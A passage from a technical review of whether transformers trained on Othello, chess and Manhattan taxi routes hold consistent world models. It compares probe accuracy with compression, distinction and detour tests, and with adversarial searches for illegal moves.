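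Liu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the length of the history. The network combines *transitions*, the changes that moves make, instead of states. For the history T, W, T, T, one layer would combine T and W into "toggle" and the last two tokens into "no change", and the next layer would combine these into "toggle". None of the intermediate vectors holds the state of the door. The result has little bearing on Othello in practice, because the construction's vectors must grow in proportion to the number of states, and Othello has far too many boards for that.

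Trained networks learn something similar on smaller problems. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to report the order of three or five objects after each of a series of rearrangements. In many of the networks, each layer appeared to combine blocks of rearrangements twice as long as in the layer before, so the current order became readable in early layers only for short histories. In some of these networks, no layer had a linear direction for the *parity* of the order, which is whether an even or an odd number of swaps produces it. Yet the networks reported the order correctly up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and the order determines the parity.

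These networks only partly match network B, because linear probes could read the full order in the late layers, where the networks were about to output it. They still show that correct behaviour doesn't make every feature of the state linearly readable.

### Why a recurrent network must keep the record

A *recurrent network* reads its input one token at a time and can't look back. It has a hidden state, a vector that it updates at each step by the same rule,

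hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where uₜ is the latest token. Each later output depends on the history only through hₜ and the tokens that follow.

Suppose a recurrent network had the same hidden state after T as after TT. If the next token were Q, it would do the same calculation both times and give the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. A network that answers every question correctly must therefore have different hidden states for an open and a closed door, even at positions where the next token doesn't depend on the door. In terms of the groupings above,

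same hidden state ⇒ same behaviour ⇒ same state of the world,

where the first step holds for every recurrent network and the second is perfect distinction. So for a recurrent network, perfect behaviour guarantees that some function can decode the state. The function is easy to describe for the door, because it consists of feeding the network a Q and reading its answer. It may not be linear, though, so a linear probe could still miss it. For Othello, decoding a board in this way could take many continuations.

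The guarantee is only that different states stay distinct. A recurrent network could count the toggles in its hidden state, or mark histories that began with TTT, and a perfect probe on the hidden state would not show whether that mark affected the answers.

The same argument establishes almost nothing about a transformer, because a later token can draw on the activations at every earlier position and in every layer. The lowest of these are the tokens themselves, so together the activations distinguish every history from every other, whatever the network has learned. Nothing forces the network to store the state of the door in the one vector that a probe usually examines. Network B has the whole record it needs, but not in a single vector.

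### When decoding and use together imply compression

Network A's door is decodable, and the network uses it, since changing the sign of d changes the answer. Compression would hold if the network used only the decoded state, but it fails, so the network must also use other information.

Let b(h) be the state of the world after a history h, and P(h) the network's probabilities for the next token. Suppose there is a function F such that

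P(h) = F(b(h)) for every legal history h.

Now take two histories s₁ and s₂ that reach the same state, and any legal continuation x. The rules fix the next state from the current state and the next token, so b(s₁x) = b(s₂x), and therefore

P(s₁x) = F(b(s₁x)) = F(b(s₂x)) = P(s₂x).

After both histories, the network gives identical probabilities at every step of every legal continuation, so it accepts the same continuations at any threshold. The argument holds up to and including the first illegal move, because no state is defined after that. The condition guarantees compression but not distinction, because F does not have to be correct.

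Researchers can't observe b inside the network, so they use a probe to compute a decoded state, b̂(h), from the activations. If P(h) depends only on b̂(h), and b̂ is right after every history, the condition holds and compression follows. If the probe is occasionally wrong, compression can still hold for a pair of histories as long as b̂ agrees between them at every step, even if it is wrong for both.

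*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls an internal model *causally complete* if its value determines the network's whole output. A causal model, the weaker notion, only has to determine some aspect of the output. The paper's example is a network trained on product reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value, but the neuron didn't determine which character came next.

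Editing experiments usually establish the weaker kind of use. Network A's answer is a function of both d and e. Changing d while leaving e alone shows that the answer depends on d, but compression requires that the answer not depend on e. If a researcher flipped d after random histories, the answer would be right for the edited door in 26 cases out of 27, an error rate of about 4%. The error rate for the gradient edits on reachable Othello boards was at most 6%, so that result could not rule out something like network A.

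A more direct test would keep the board encoding and replace the rest of the activations with those from a different history that reaches the same board. If the output depended only on the encoded board, it would stay the same. Li, Guo and Andreas used a related technique, activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input to find out which ones affect the output.

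The condition must also hold at every later step. A network could use only the decoded door for its predictions after T or W, but use the first three tokens of the history after Q. Its next-token predictions after T and TTT would be identical, but its predictions of the answer, one token later, would differ. A transformer can do this because it can attend to the original tokens again at each new token. Vafa and colleagues found a gap of this sort in the network trained on random walks. Its compression score was 1.00 when they checked only the first token of each continuation and 0.50 when they checked full continuations.

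In a recurrent network, by contrast, we only need to establish the condition for the whole hidden state at one step. If later steps use nothing from hₜ except the decoded door, their outputs depend only on the door and the new tokens.

### Averages over chosen histories

Probes and compression tests can disagree even about a network that answers from its encoded state, just because it makes occasional mistakes.

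Suppose a network encodes the door wrongly after one history in 1,000, at random, and always answers from its encoding. A probe that reads the encoding is right 99.9% of the time. About a quarter of the tokens in random play are answers, so a compression test with 1,500 checks per pair, as in Othello, includes about 375 answers. The network gives different answers after the two histories in a pair if its encoding is wrong after exactly one of them. This happens about once in 500 answers, so the same small fault reduces a pair's chance of passing to about 47%.

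The compression test can also err in the other direction, by missing a real difference in behaviour. If network A were changed to give wrong answers only after histories that begin with ten toggles, a test of 1,000 random pairs would still give a perfect compression score about 97% of the time, because only about one random history in 59,000 begins that way. The network would still behave differently after some equivalent histories, and a tester who knew to try histories beginning with ten toggles would find this immediately.

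Probes and compression tests also tend to use different histories. Garg's probe accuracies are averages over all but the final moves of random games, whereas the Othello compression test follows every pair from a short opening to the end. An error confined to late boards would lower the probe's average only slightly, but could make the model fail the compression test on nearly every pair.

Unfamiliar histories matter most when a network computes its answer from something other than the state. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 inputs, each equally likely to toggle a bit or leave it alone. The transformers were almost perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but less accurate when toggles were more or less common or the sequences were longer. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, stayed perfect in these tests.

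Their explanation is that the transformers count the toggles and then look up whether the count is odd, as network B does, so they fail on counts that were rare in training. This is plausible because only about one sequence in 25,000 has 70 or more toggles when toggles occur half the time, but more than half of sequences do when toggles occur 70% of the time. Compression would fail in the same way, because two histories that leave the bit in the same state can have very different counts.

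In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks through Manhattan. A compression test for this network compares two routes of the same length that reach the same intersection with the same destination. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the correct intersection could be decoded from the activations at the end of both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test.

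Beckmann and colleagues then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, making the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while both routes still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. They conclude that the failures come from the difficulty of the whole ride, not from a mismatch at the point where the two routes meet. These rides combine lengths and distances that training almost never included.

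The evidence for that conclusion is good, but it doesn't show that the network is consistent. A pair fails only when the network accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. If difficulty depended only on the intersection, the destination and the continuation, the network would make the same errors after both routes. When a pair fails, something about the route must still be affecting the taxi's later moves.

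### The four combinations

In the table, "decodable" means that a probe can read the state at the latest position of a history that doesn't end in a question, and "consistent" means that the network passes both the compression and distinction tests.

| Decodable | Consistent | Door network | Closest trained or untested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answers from d alone | The synthetic Othello network, on the histories tested so far |
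| Yes | No | Network A, which also uses how the history began | The Manhattan network trained on random walks (Vafa and colleagues; Beckmann and colleagues) |
| No | Yes | Network B, up to its maximum length | In part, the permutation networks in which parity is not linearly readable |
| No | No | Gives answers unrelated to the door | An untrained transformer on the Manhattan routes, with a probe accuracy of 0.10 and a compression score of 0 |

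## Test results for the networks trained on random and on expert games

Vafa and colleagues ran their compression and distinction tests on both Othello networks, using the trained parameters that Li and colleagues had released, and on an untrained network for comparison. Each score is the average of 1,000 repetitions, and no standard error exceeds 0.01.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
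|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network accepted the same continuations for 98% of the pairs of histories that reach the same board, and it almost always distinguished different boards. The championship network accepted the same continuations for at most four same-board pairs in 1,000, since its compression score rounds to zero.

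The championship network does no better on compression than an untrained network with random parameters, but the distinction scores show that it learned something. Of the championship network's separating continuations, 65% are genuine, compared with only 2% of the untrained network's. The untrained network gives each of the 60 squares a probability near 1/60, or 1.7%, so chance differences between histories push squares above and below the 1% threshold, and the network constantly separates histories as a result.

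The distinction scores are a poor measure of how well the championship network has learned the rules. Even an ideal predictor of expert play, which gives illegal moves zero probability and each legal move the probability that an expert would choose it, could score poorly. Suppose that it gives more than 1% to only one legal move in three on the test boards. When a single move is legal on one board and illegal on another, the predictor always rejects it on the second board, but accepts it on the first only a third of the time. Its recall on such moves would be 0.33, close to the championship network's 0.27. Its precision would also be below 1, because it would sometimes accept a move on one board and reject the same move on another where it is legal but bad.

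### Whether older measures rate the two networks alike

Vafa and colleagues write that existing measures show the two networks "performing similarly", but they give no Othello figures for those measures. Li and colleagues had already tested the same two networks on both kinds of measure, the legality of the top move and the accuracy of probes. On legality, the networks look similar in their success rates (94.83% and 99.99%) but not in their error rates (5.17% and 0.01%).

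The table gives the error rates of Li and colleagues' black/white/empty probes.

| Probe error (%) | Untrained | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, best layer | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Linear, last layer | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer, best layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Two-layer, last layer | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

At the network layer where it is most accurate, the two-layer probe mislabels about six squares per board in the championship network and about one in the synthetic network. If all the errors are about colour, the probe gets the colour wrong for 18% of the discs in the championship network and 3% in the synthetic one. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because Li and colleagues repeated the probe training 100 times and the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points.

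A linear probe on the last layer, trained with Li and colleagues' labels, hardly separates the networks, giving 24.3% for the championship network and 23.1% for the synthetic one. The remark may come from this result, because Vafa and colleagues used the same kind of probe for the Manhattan networks. But a linear probe for black and white picks up little about the colours of the discs even in the synthetic network, which encodes them as "mine" and "yours". The similarity therefore reflects the labels, and a better-chosen probe would have shown a difference.

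No paper appears to report fitting a linear mine/yours probe to the championship network, although that is the obvious next step. Nanda and colleagues, Garg, and Cao and colleagues all probed the synthetic network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, probed networks they had trained themselves on more than 20 million random games.

On the synthetic network, the linear mine/yours probe had a lower error rate than the two-layer black/white probe at every layer, by 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points. A similar gain on the championship network would give an error rate of about 5% to 8%, still more than ten times the synthetic network's best of 0.4%. This rough estimate assumes that the championship network also records discs relative to the player to move, which nobody seems to have checked.

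The two-layer results still show that the championship network tracks flips to some extent. Garg's best baseline without flips had an error rate of 20% on random games, about twice the championship network's 9.4%. By Garg's formula, the probe removes about half of the baseline's error, compared with about 91% for the synthetic network. The comparison is approximate because discs may flip more or less often in expert games than in random ones, which would change the baseline.

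The two-layer probe's error rate on the synthetic network keeps falling until the seventh layer. On the championship network, it falls from 12.8% after the first layer to 9.4% after the fourth, then rises steadily. The later layers of the championship network may be replacing details of the board with information that helps choose between good moves, but the probe results can't confirm this.

### Replacing moves in the middle of a game

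Vafa and colleagues' detour test is closer to ordinary use. The network plays a game against itself, choosing its top move each time. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replace that move with a different legal one, chosen at random in the *random* version and ranked lowest by the network in the *adversarial* version. The table shows the percentage of valid games, meaning those in which every move is legal.

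| Moves replaced | Championship, random | Championship, adversarial | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

When the researchers replaced 10% of moves at random, 5% of games stayed valid for the network trained on championship games, compared with 97% for the network trained on synthetic games. Judging by the standard errors, each figure is based on about 100 games.

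Vafa and colleagues conclude that the championship network "fails immediately". Converting the figures into errors per move gives a milder picture. With 10% of moves replaced, the network chooses about 54 of the 60 moves itself. If its chance of an illegal move is r each time, then

(1 − r)⁵⁴ = 0.05,

so r is about 5.4%. This is almost exactly its error rate on real expert games (5.17%), at which a whole game would be valid only about 4% of the time. The same calculation gives roughly 10% with a quarter of moves replaced and 14% with half replaced, although each of those figures rests on about one surviving game. So the network gets worse as its games become stranger, but even on boards that random moves have largely shaped, its top move is legal most of the time. An untrained network's top move is legal about 7% of the time.

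The 100% in the first row is surprising, because a network that errs on one move in nineteen should rarely complete a legal game. The way the games were produced may explain it. In the Manhattan version, each ride had a different origin and destination, and the network then always chose its top direction. Vafa and colleagues describe the Othello version only as analogous. A network that always plays its top move plays the same game every time from the same start. If the games began with one of the four opening moves, the first row therefore covers at most four different games, and these would be the ones in which the network is most confident. The 1% row fits this explanation. About 55% of its games would have no replaced move, so if all of those stayed valid, only a quarter to a third of the games with a replaced move did.

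Yuan and Søgaard ran a different test of short sequences, in which a network continued real games by two moves instead of one. For networks trained from scratch on the expert games, the share of illegal moves rose from about 4–6% to 22–28%. For networks trained on all the random games, it rose from under 0.1% to 3–6%. This increase is hard to explain, because once the network has its own first move as input, predicting the second should be an ordinary next-move prediction. Like the detour test, the result suggests that networks trained on expert games go wrong quickly, but it probably also reflects the two-move procedure.

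The detour test has an advantage over the compression and distinction tests because it uses only the top move and so needs no probability threshold. An ideal predictor of experts might give many legal moves a probability near zero, but it would never rank an illegal move first, because experts never play one. Each invalid game therefore results from a mistake about the rules or the board. The test does not show whether the network would have made the same mistake in a familiar game, since an expert would avoid most of the replacement moves.

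### Why the championship network fails

The championship network's scores may understate its ability, because a 1% threshold measures which legal moves experts prefer as well as which moves are legal. This must partly explain its distinction recall, and it could turn small differences in probability into compression failures. But the threshold can't explain everything, because one in nineteen of the network's top moves is illegal on held-out expert games, a test that has no threshold and uses the kind of games the network was trained on.

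The network's low scores may also come partly from test histories that are unlike its training games. The histories in the compression test come from random openings, and the detours take the network into positions that experts would rarely allow. Both probably lower the scores, but they don't fully explain them, because the network also makes mistakes in games between experts. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) counts how often the last two to six moves of each test sequence also end a training sequence of the same length. Researchers could use this count to measure how unfamiliar the compression test's histories are and check whether failures are more common after rare runs of moves. A simpler check would be to run the compression test on pairs of expert games that reach the same board in different orders. Vafa and colleagues did not report such a test. I expect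 the championship network would do badly on it too, since one disagreement in about 280 checks is enough for a score of zero.

A shortage of training games explains more of the evidence. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models from scratch on different numbers of games, and the table shows how often the models' top move was illegal in new games of the same kind.

| Training games | Illegal top moves, expert games (%) | Illegal top moves, random games (%) |
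|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21–50 | 36–74 |
| 20,000 | 5–18 | 24–38 |
| About 120,000 (all expert games) | 4–6 | not tested |
| 200,000 | none available | 14–21 |
| 2 million | none available | 8–16 |
| 20 million (all random games) | none available | under 0.1 |

At every training set size where both kinds of data exist, models trained on random games make more illegal moves than models trained on expert games. Even models trained on 2 million random games do worse than models trained on about 120,000 expert games. The synthetic network's nearly perfect record of legal moves therefore depends on its 20 million training games, and a network trained on 112,000 random games would probably also fail the compression test.

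The columns are not strictly comparable, because each model was tested on the kind of game it had trained on. Expert games are more predictable, and a model can often choose a legal top move just by recognising a common situation. Models trained on the larger sets may also have taken more training steps, since Yuan and Søgaard used default settings throughout.

The size of the network matters much less. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained networks with one to eight layers on their random games, and even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time. The championship network has the same success rate with eight layers, but it trained on far less data. They also found that probes after the first layer did about equally well in networks of one, four and eight layers. Nanda and colleagues' probes of the synthetic network had an error rate of 9.1% after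 the first layer, close to the 9.4% that was the best result for Li and colleagues' two-layer probe on the championship network. The probes and games differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the championship network's board is about as good as the rough one that a single layer can learn to build from plenty of random games.

The effect of the number of games depends partly on how the players chose their moves. Random games contain every legal move on a given kind of board equally often, so a square that players never choose there is almost certainly illegal. In expert games, players may also avoid a square because it gives away a corner. The training data then contain little to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, and distinguishing them would not improve the network's predictions, since the best prediction for both is near zero. More games of the same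 quality would help only slowly with this distinction. They would help more with learning which discs flip, because predicting good moves also depends on the colours of the discs.

A network can learn the rules from strategic games if it has enough of them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes a chess network of the same architecture that predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was trained on 16 million human games played online, over 100 times as many games as the championship network had. Online players also make many more bad moves than championship players, so the two sets of games differ in variety too.

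Li and colleagues interpret the championship network more favorably. They write that it learned to make "strategically good" moves instead of learning the rules, because their saliency maps showed that squares unrelated to legality affected its predictions. They did not measure how good its moves were, and learning strategy does not replace learning the rules. A network has to work out which discs would flip to predict an expert's move, and this one often fails to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones.

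Most likely, the championship network represents the board inaccurately because it saw too few games, and the threshold and the random openings make its failure look more complete than it is. Two training runs would test this, one on 112,000 random games and the other on 20 million games between strong Othello programs. If the first network failed the compression test and the second passed, the number of games would be the main cause. If both failed, the choice of moves would matter as well. Yuan and Søgaard varied the number of games of each kind, but they did not run compression tests.

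### The synthetic network's remaining errors

The synthetic network also makes illegal moves, and their rate depends on how one counts them. Li and colleagues found that its top move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Cao and colleagues had the same kind of network play 1,000 games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 115 of the games (11.5%) contained at least one illegal move.

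Their figure of 7.1% at move 58 is easy to misread. The caption of their chart describes it as the probability of an illegal move at that point in the game. Their account of the method, however, describes a running total. If p(t) is the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves together at move t, the curve shows

1 − (1 − p(1))(1 − p(2)) … (1 − p(t)),

which is the chance of having made at least one illegal move by then. The counts of games support the second description. By the end of the curve, 891 games were still legal, and 885 stayed legal to the end, so only six went wrong after that. A 7.1% chance of an illegal move at a single late turn would have spoiled about 60. The 7.1% is lower than 11.5% partly because the curve leaves out each game once it has broken a rule, and those are the games where the network was most likely to go wrong.

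The probes' accuracy drops on late boards, which is evidence that the network's errors become more frequent towards the end of a game. This curve is not evidence of that, because a running total naturally rises during a game.

The 11.5% corresponds to an average of about 0.2% per move, since

(1 − 0.0021)⁵⁸ ≈ 0.885.

This is about twenty times the top-move error rate, but the two figures are consistent. Suppose there are ten legal moves, and the network gives each a probability of 9.98% and spreads the remaining 0.2% over the 50 illegal squares. Its top move is legal by a wide margin, but a player who samples from these probabilities will pick an illegal move once in 500 turns on average. Over 58 turns, that happens in about one game in nine.

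The compression test also misses most of these errors. With a threshold of 1%, the network counts as rejecting every illegal move in the example, after any history. A network can therefore score 0.98 and still make an illegal move in one sampled game out of nine.

The network made slightly more top-move errors in the detour games than expected from Li and colleagues' rate of 0.01% per move. At that rate, under 1% of games would be invalid, but about 18 of the 800 games (2%) were invalid across the eight cells with replaced moves. This small difference suggests that the network's top moves are a little less reliable in games it plays itself than in random ones.

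Cao and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside the network when a move breaks a rule, but they first checked how its encoded board changes after a legal move. They paired each of 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that didn't flip that disc. A probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that disc differed by 14.0 on average between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The encoded board therefore follows single flips very closely, which an average over 64 squares can't show.

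They then took 800 games and, at almost every move, made copies of the game with an illegal move in place of the one played. They trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer to tell the legal moves from the illegal ones. The probes were right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four labels, one for legal moves and one for each of three types of illegal move, they were right 78% of the time. The probes were worst at recognising moves to occupied squares, which is odd because occupied squares are the part of the board that probes read most easily.

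Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. Illegal moves tended to change them less than usual. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the method scored the illegal move higher 68% of the time, or 75% after they converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder. At their chosen cut-off, it caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones, so it is too unreliable to be a practical detector.

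The compression and distinction tests do not measure the behavior in these last experiments. Vafa and colleagues define recovery only for legal histories, so a network could meet the definition perfectly and still carry on after an illegal move as if nothing had happened.

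## Street maps and chess: accurate probes with inconsistent behaviour

The networks trained on taxi routes and on chess games have accurate probes but behave inconsistently, whereas accurate probes and consistent behaviour go together in the two Othello networks.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used records of taxi rides within Manhattan from early 2014. They matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest of 4,580 intersections, which are connected by 9,846 stretches of street. A training sequence gives the origin, the destination, a compass direction for each step of the route, and a token that ends the ride. A direction is legal if a street leaves the current intersection that way, and the ride may end only at the destination. Only the first two tokens name intersections, so a network has to infer the taxi's position along the route from the directions.

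The state consists of the current intersection and the destination. There are 4,580² such pairs, about 21 million, plus one state for finished rides.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of route. The first is the shortest path between the endpoints of each real taxi ride, and the second is the shortest path after they added random delays to the streets. For the third, they ignored the taxi records, picked a random starting point and a length from 3 to 100, and took a random street at every intersection. The table shows results for a linear probe on the last layer, trained to identify the current intersection.

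| Trained on | Routes (millions) | Top direction legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 31 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

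Given new pairs of endpoints, the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Yet when two routes led to the same state, it accepted the same continuations after both for only one pair of routes in ten. The network trained on random walks did so for half of the pairs, although its probe is almost never wrong. The difference between the two networks may not be due to the kind of route they trained on, because the random-walk network also had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 89 million, and trained on about 39 times as many tokens.

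The probe tests only part of the state. Each of its 4,580 labels gives the current location but not the destination, so it covers 4,580 states, one for every possible destination. The destination is the second token of every history, and a transformer can look it up at any time. But the probe can't show whether the network correctly combines the location and destination, and the choice of route depends on both.

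The probe also tests the network at a single point in the ride, while the compression test covers the rest of it. This is consistent with the random-walk network's compression scores, which are perfect for single next directions but 0.50 for full continuations. The network's predictions for two routes agree where the routes meet, as the probe would suggest, and diverge only later.

When two random walks of equal length reach the same intersection, the routes they took do not affect where they go next. An ideal predictor of random walks would therefore pass the test, as would an ideal predictor of random Othello games, so the score of 0.50 reflects a real fault in the model.

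The score of the shortest-path network is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues found that its compression is worse at intersections with more two-way streets. A taxi can legally double back only on a two-way street, and a shortest path never doubles back. The network may have learned to reject the direction the taxi came from, which would make the directions it accepts at these intersections depend on the route. Vafa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

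### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of each network's chosen directions with other legal ones, as in the Othello detours, and made sure the taxi could still reach its destination after each change. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Directions replaced | Shortest paths, random | Shortest paths, adversarial | Random walks, random | Random walks, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
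| 0% | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 66 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 8 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 | 93 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 | 51 |

In the 1% row, a single detour was nearly always enough to make the shortest-path network's route invalid, even though the linear probe identifies the right intersection 91% of the time on ordinary routes. The network's routes average about 39 directions, so the chance that a route has no replaced direction is 0.99³⁹, or about 68%, which is almost exactly the share of routes that stayed valid.

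Detours barely affected the random-walk network until they made up half of the route. The detour test uses only the network's top-ranked direction, so the compression failures must mostly concern directions that the network accepts but doesn't rank first. These failures hardly matter for planning a route, but they would matter to somebody who sampled from the network's probabilities or used them to list the available streets.

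### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues had each network produce 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and wrote an algorithm to draw the map those routes imply. The algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds each real street that a route follows. When a route takes a direction that doesn't exist, the algorithm invents the street that makes as much of the remaining route legal as possible. The map for the random-walk network contains streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When limited to four streets per intersection and half a mile per street, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the routes.

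These routes are harder than the ones in training, and the share that were legal fell from over 95% on familiar pairs of endpoints to between 65% and 80%. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a correct map with occasional errors would look just as bad. They took true routes, relabelled one direction at random in 20% of them (the random-walk network's error rate), and reconstructed the map again. The new map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

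This control rules out errors in writing down a direction, but it does not rule out a network that has an accurate street map and loses track of the taxi's position. If the taxi were at one intersection and the network continued as if it were at another half a mile away, the algorithm would have to invent a street between the two, producing a flyover even though the network's map was correct. Beckmann and colleagues argue more generally that a map reconstructed from outputs can't be used to tell whether the network's map is incoherent or the mechanisms that locate the taxi on it are faulty. From their analysis of the random-walk network's internals, they conclude that it contains a highly faithful map but navigates it unreliably. The high probe accuracy fits their account better than it fits a jumbled map.

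The training objective matters as well as the routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers trained on the Manhattan rides to predict their own next internal vector as well as the next token. The map reconstructed from them was visibly closer to the true one than the map from ordinary training. This makes sense if the extra objective pushes a network to store in its latest vector the information it will need later, as a recurrent network must.

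### Attacking chess networks

The Manhattan scores depend on a probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, do without one by looking only at the move that a network would play. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a history s, and m(s) the network's chosen move. The network is *sound* if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s with W(s) ≠ ∅.

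Soundness is a weaker condition than recovery, since a sound network could still reject most legal moves. It also doesn't require consistency, because a sound network may choose different legal moves after two histories that reach the same board. But an unsound network can't have recovered the game at a threshold of 1%. The vocabulary has 71 tokens, so the most probable one always has a probability of at least 1.4% and counts as accepted.

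Nobody can check every history, so Balogh and Jelasity search for counterexamples. An adversary plays White from an opening of ten moves (counting each player's moves separately), and the network answers with its most probable move. The adversary plays only legal moves and wins if the network replies with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. Balogh and Jelasity ran each adversary from 1,000 openings taken from the network's own training games.

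The researchers trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Each network had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three training sets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the site Lichess. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second replaced the actual next move with equal probability on every legal move, so that the network did not have to predict which legal moves players prefer. The other two added a linear board probe to each of these objectives and trained the probe and the network together.

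None of the 24 networks was sound. The table gives the percentage of games in which each adversary succeeded against three networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

| How the adversary picks its legal move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite | 42 | 17 | 29 |
| At random | 95 | 67 | 11 |
| The network's least favourite | 95 | 52 | 7 |
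| The move that most misleads the board probe | 89 | 54 | 6 |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most probable | 99.6 | 97 | 39 |

The last adversary, which looks one move ahead, was always the strongest. Playing the move the network ranked lowest, as Vafa and colleagues did for their adversarial detours, usually did no more damage than playing a random one.

The 29% success rate against the human-game network mostly reflects resignations. Seventy percent of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually just after a blunder, so training on them favours predicting the end of a game that isn't over. Premature endings account for a small part of the successes against most of the other networks.

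### Whether the chess networks use the probed board

Joint training separates probe accuracy from behaviour most clearly. The table compares an ordinary network, whose probe Balogh and Jelasity trained afterwards, with one trained together with its probe, both under the strongest attack.

| Training games | Probe accuracy, trained afterwards (%) | Probe accuracy, trained jointly (%) | Attack success, trained afterwards (%) | Attack success, trained jointly (%) |
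|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| 16 million human | 97.0 | 100.0 | 39 | 35 |

For the network trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised probe accuracy to 100%, to the precision reported, but the adversary still forced an error in nearly every game. Probe accuracy was measured on ordinary unseen games, so it may be lower in the positions that the adversary reaches. Empty squares, which are easy to classify, also raise the accuracy of the ordinary networks' probes. On squares that hold a piece, or that the probe predicts hold one, the 95.5% accuracy drops to 88%.

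Balogh and Jelasity tested in several ways whether the networks choose moves using the board that the probe reads. If they do, moves that mislead the probe should also lead the network to reply illegally. An adversary that chose such moves made the probe much less accurate, but it caused illegal replies from the network trained on 10 million random games less often than random moves did.

They then looked at the illegal replies. A network that followed a wrongly encoded board would play moves that were legal on that board. Only 14% of the same network's illegal replies were legal on the probe's board, and 5% when the network had trained jointly with its probe. (The paper's text gives this ratio the other way round from the table's caption, but only the caption fits the conclusion.) The share was 26% to 58% for networks trained on 500,000 games, so some of their errors may come from a faulty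 board.

Another test compares two gradients at the last layer's vector. One is the direction in which a small change to the vector would most increase the probe's error, and the other is the direction in which it would most increase the next-token error. Their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.03 in every network. This suggests that they were almost perpendicular, but the average would also be near zero if they agreed in some positions and opposed each other in others.

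Balogh and Jelasity also compared the legal moves on the probe's board with the moves the network predicts at a 1% threshold, and found clear disagreement. This is unsurprising for networks trained to predict human moves, because people avoid most legal moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) uses a similar comparison to score language models, measuring how closely the legal moves in a predicted chess position match those in the actual one. Usefully, a misplaced piece then counts only as far as it changes which moves are legal.

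They conclude that in most of the models the extracted boards have no causal role in next-token prediction. But none of their tests edited the activations, and a researcher who did edit them had earlier reached the opposite conclusion.

### Why edits found a causal role

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million Lichess games, written out one character at a time. His best probes classified 99.1% and 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% for untrained networks. He then found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

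An edit that merely stopped the network from choosing that piece would produce much of this gain. But the edited network's moves were legal 92.0% of the time on the altered board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the piece was gone. A queen moving to the emptied square is one example. The edit therefore also changed which moves the network treated as possible for other pieces.

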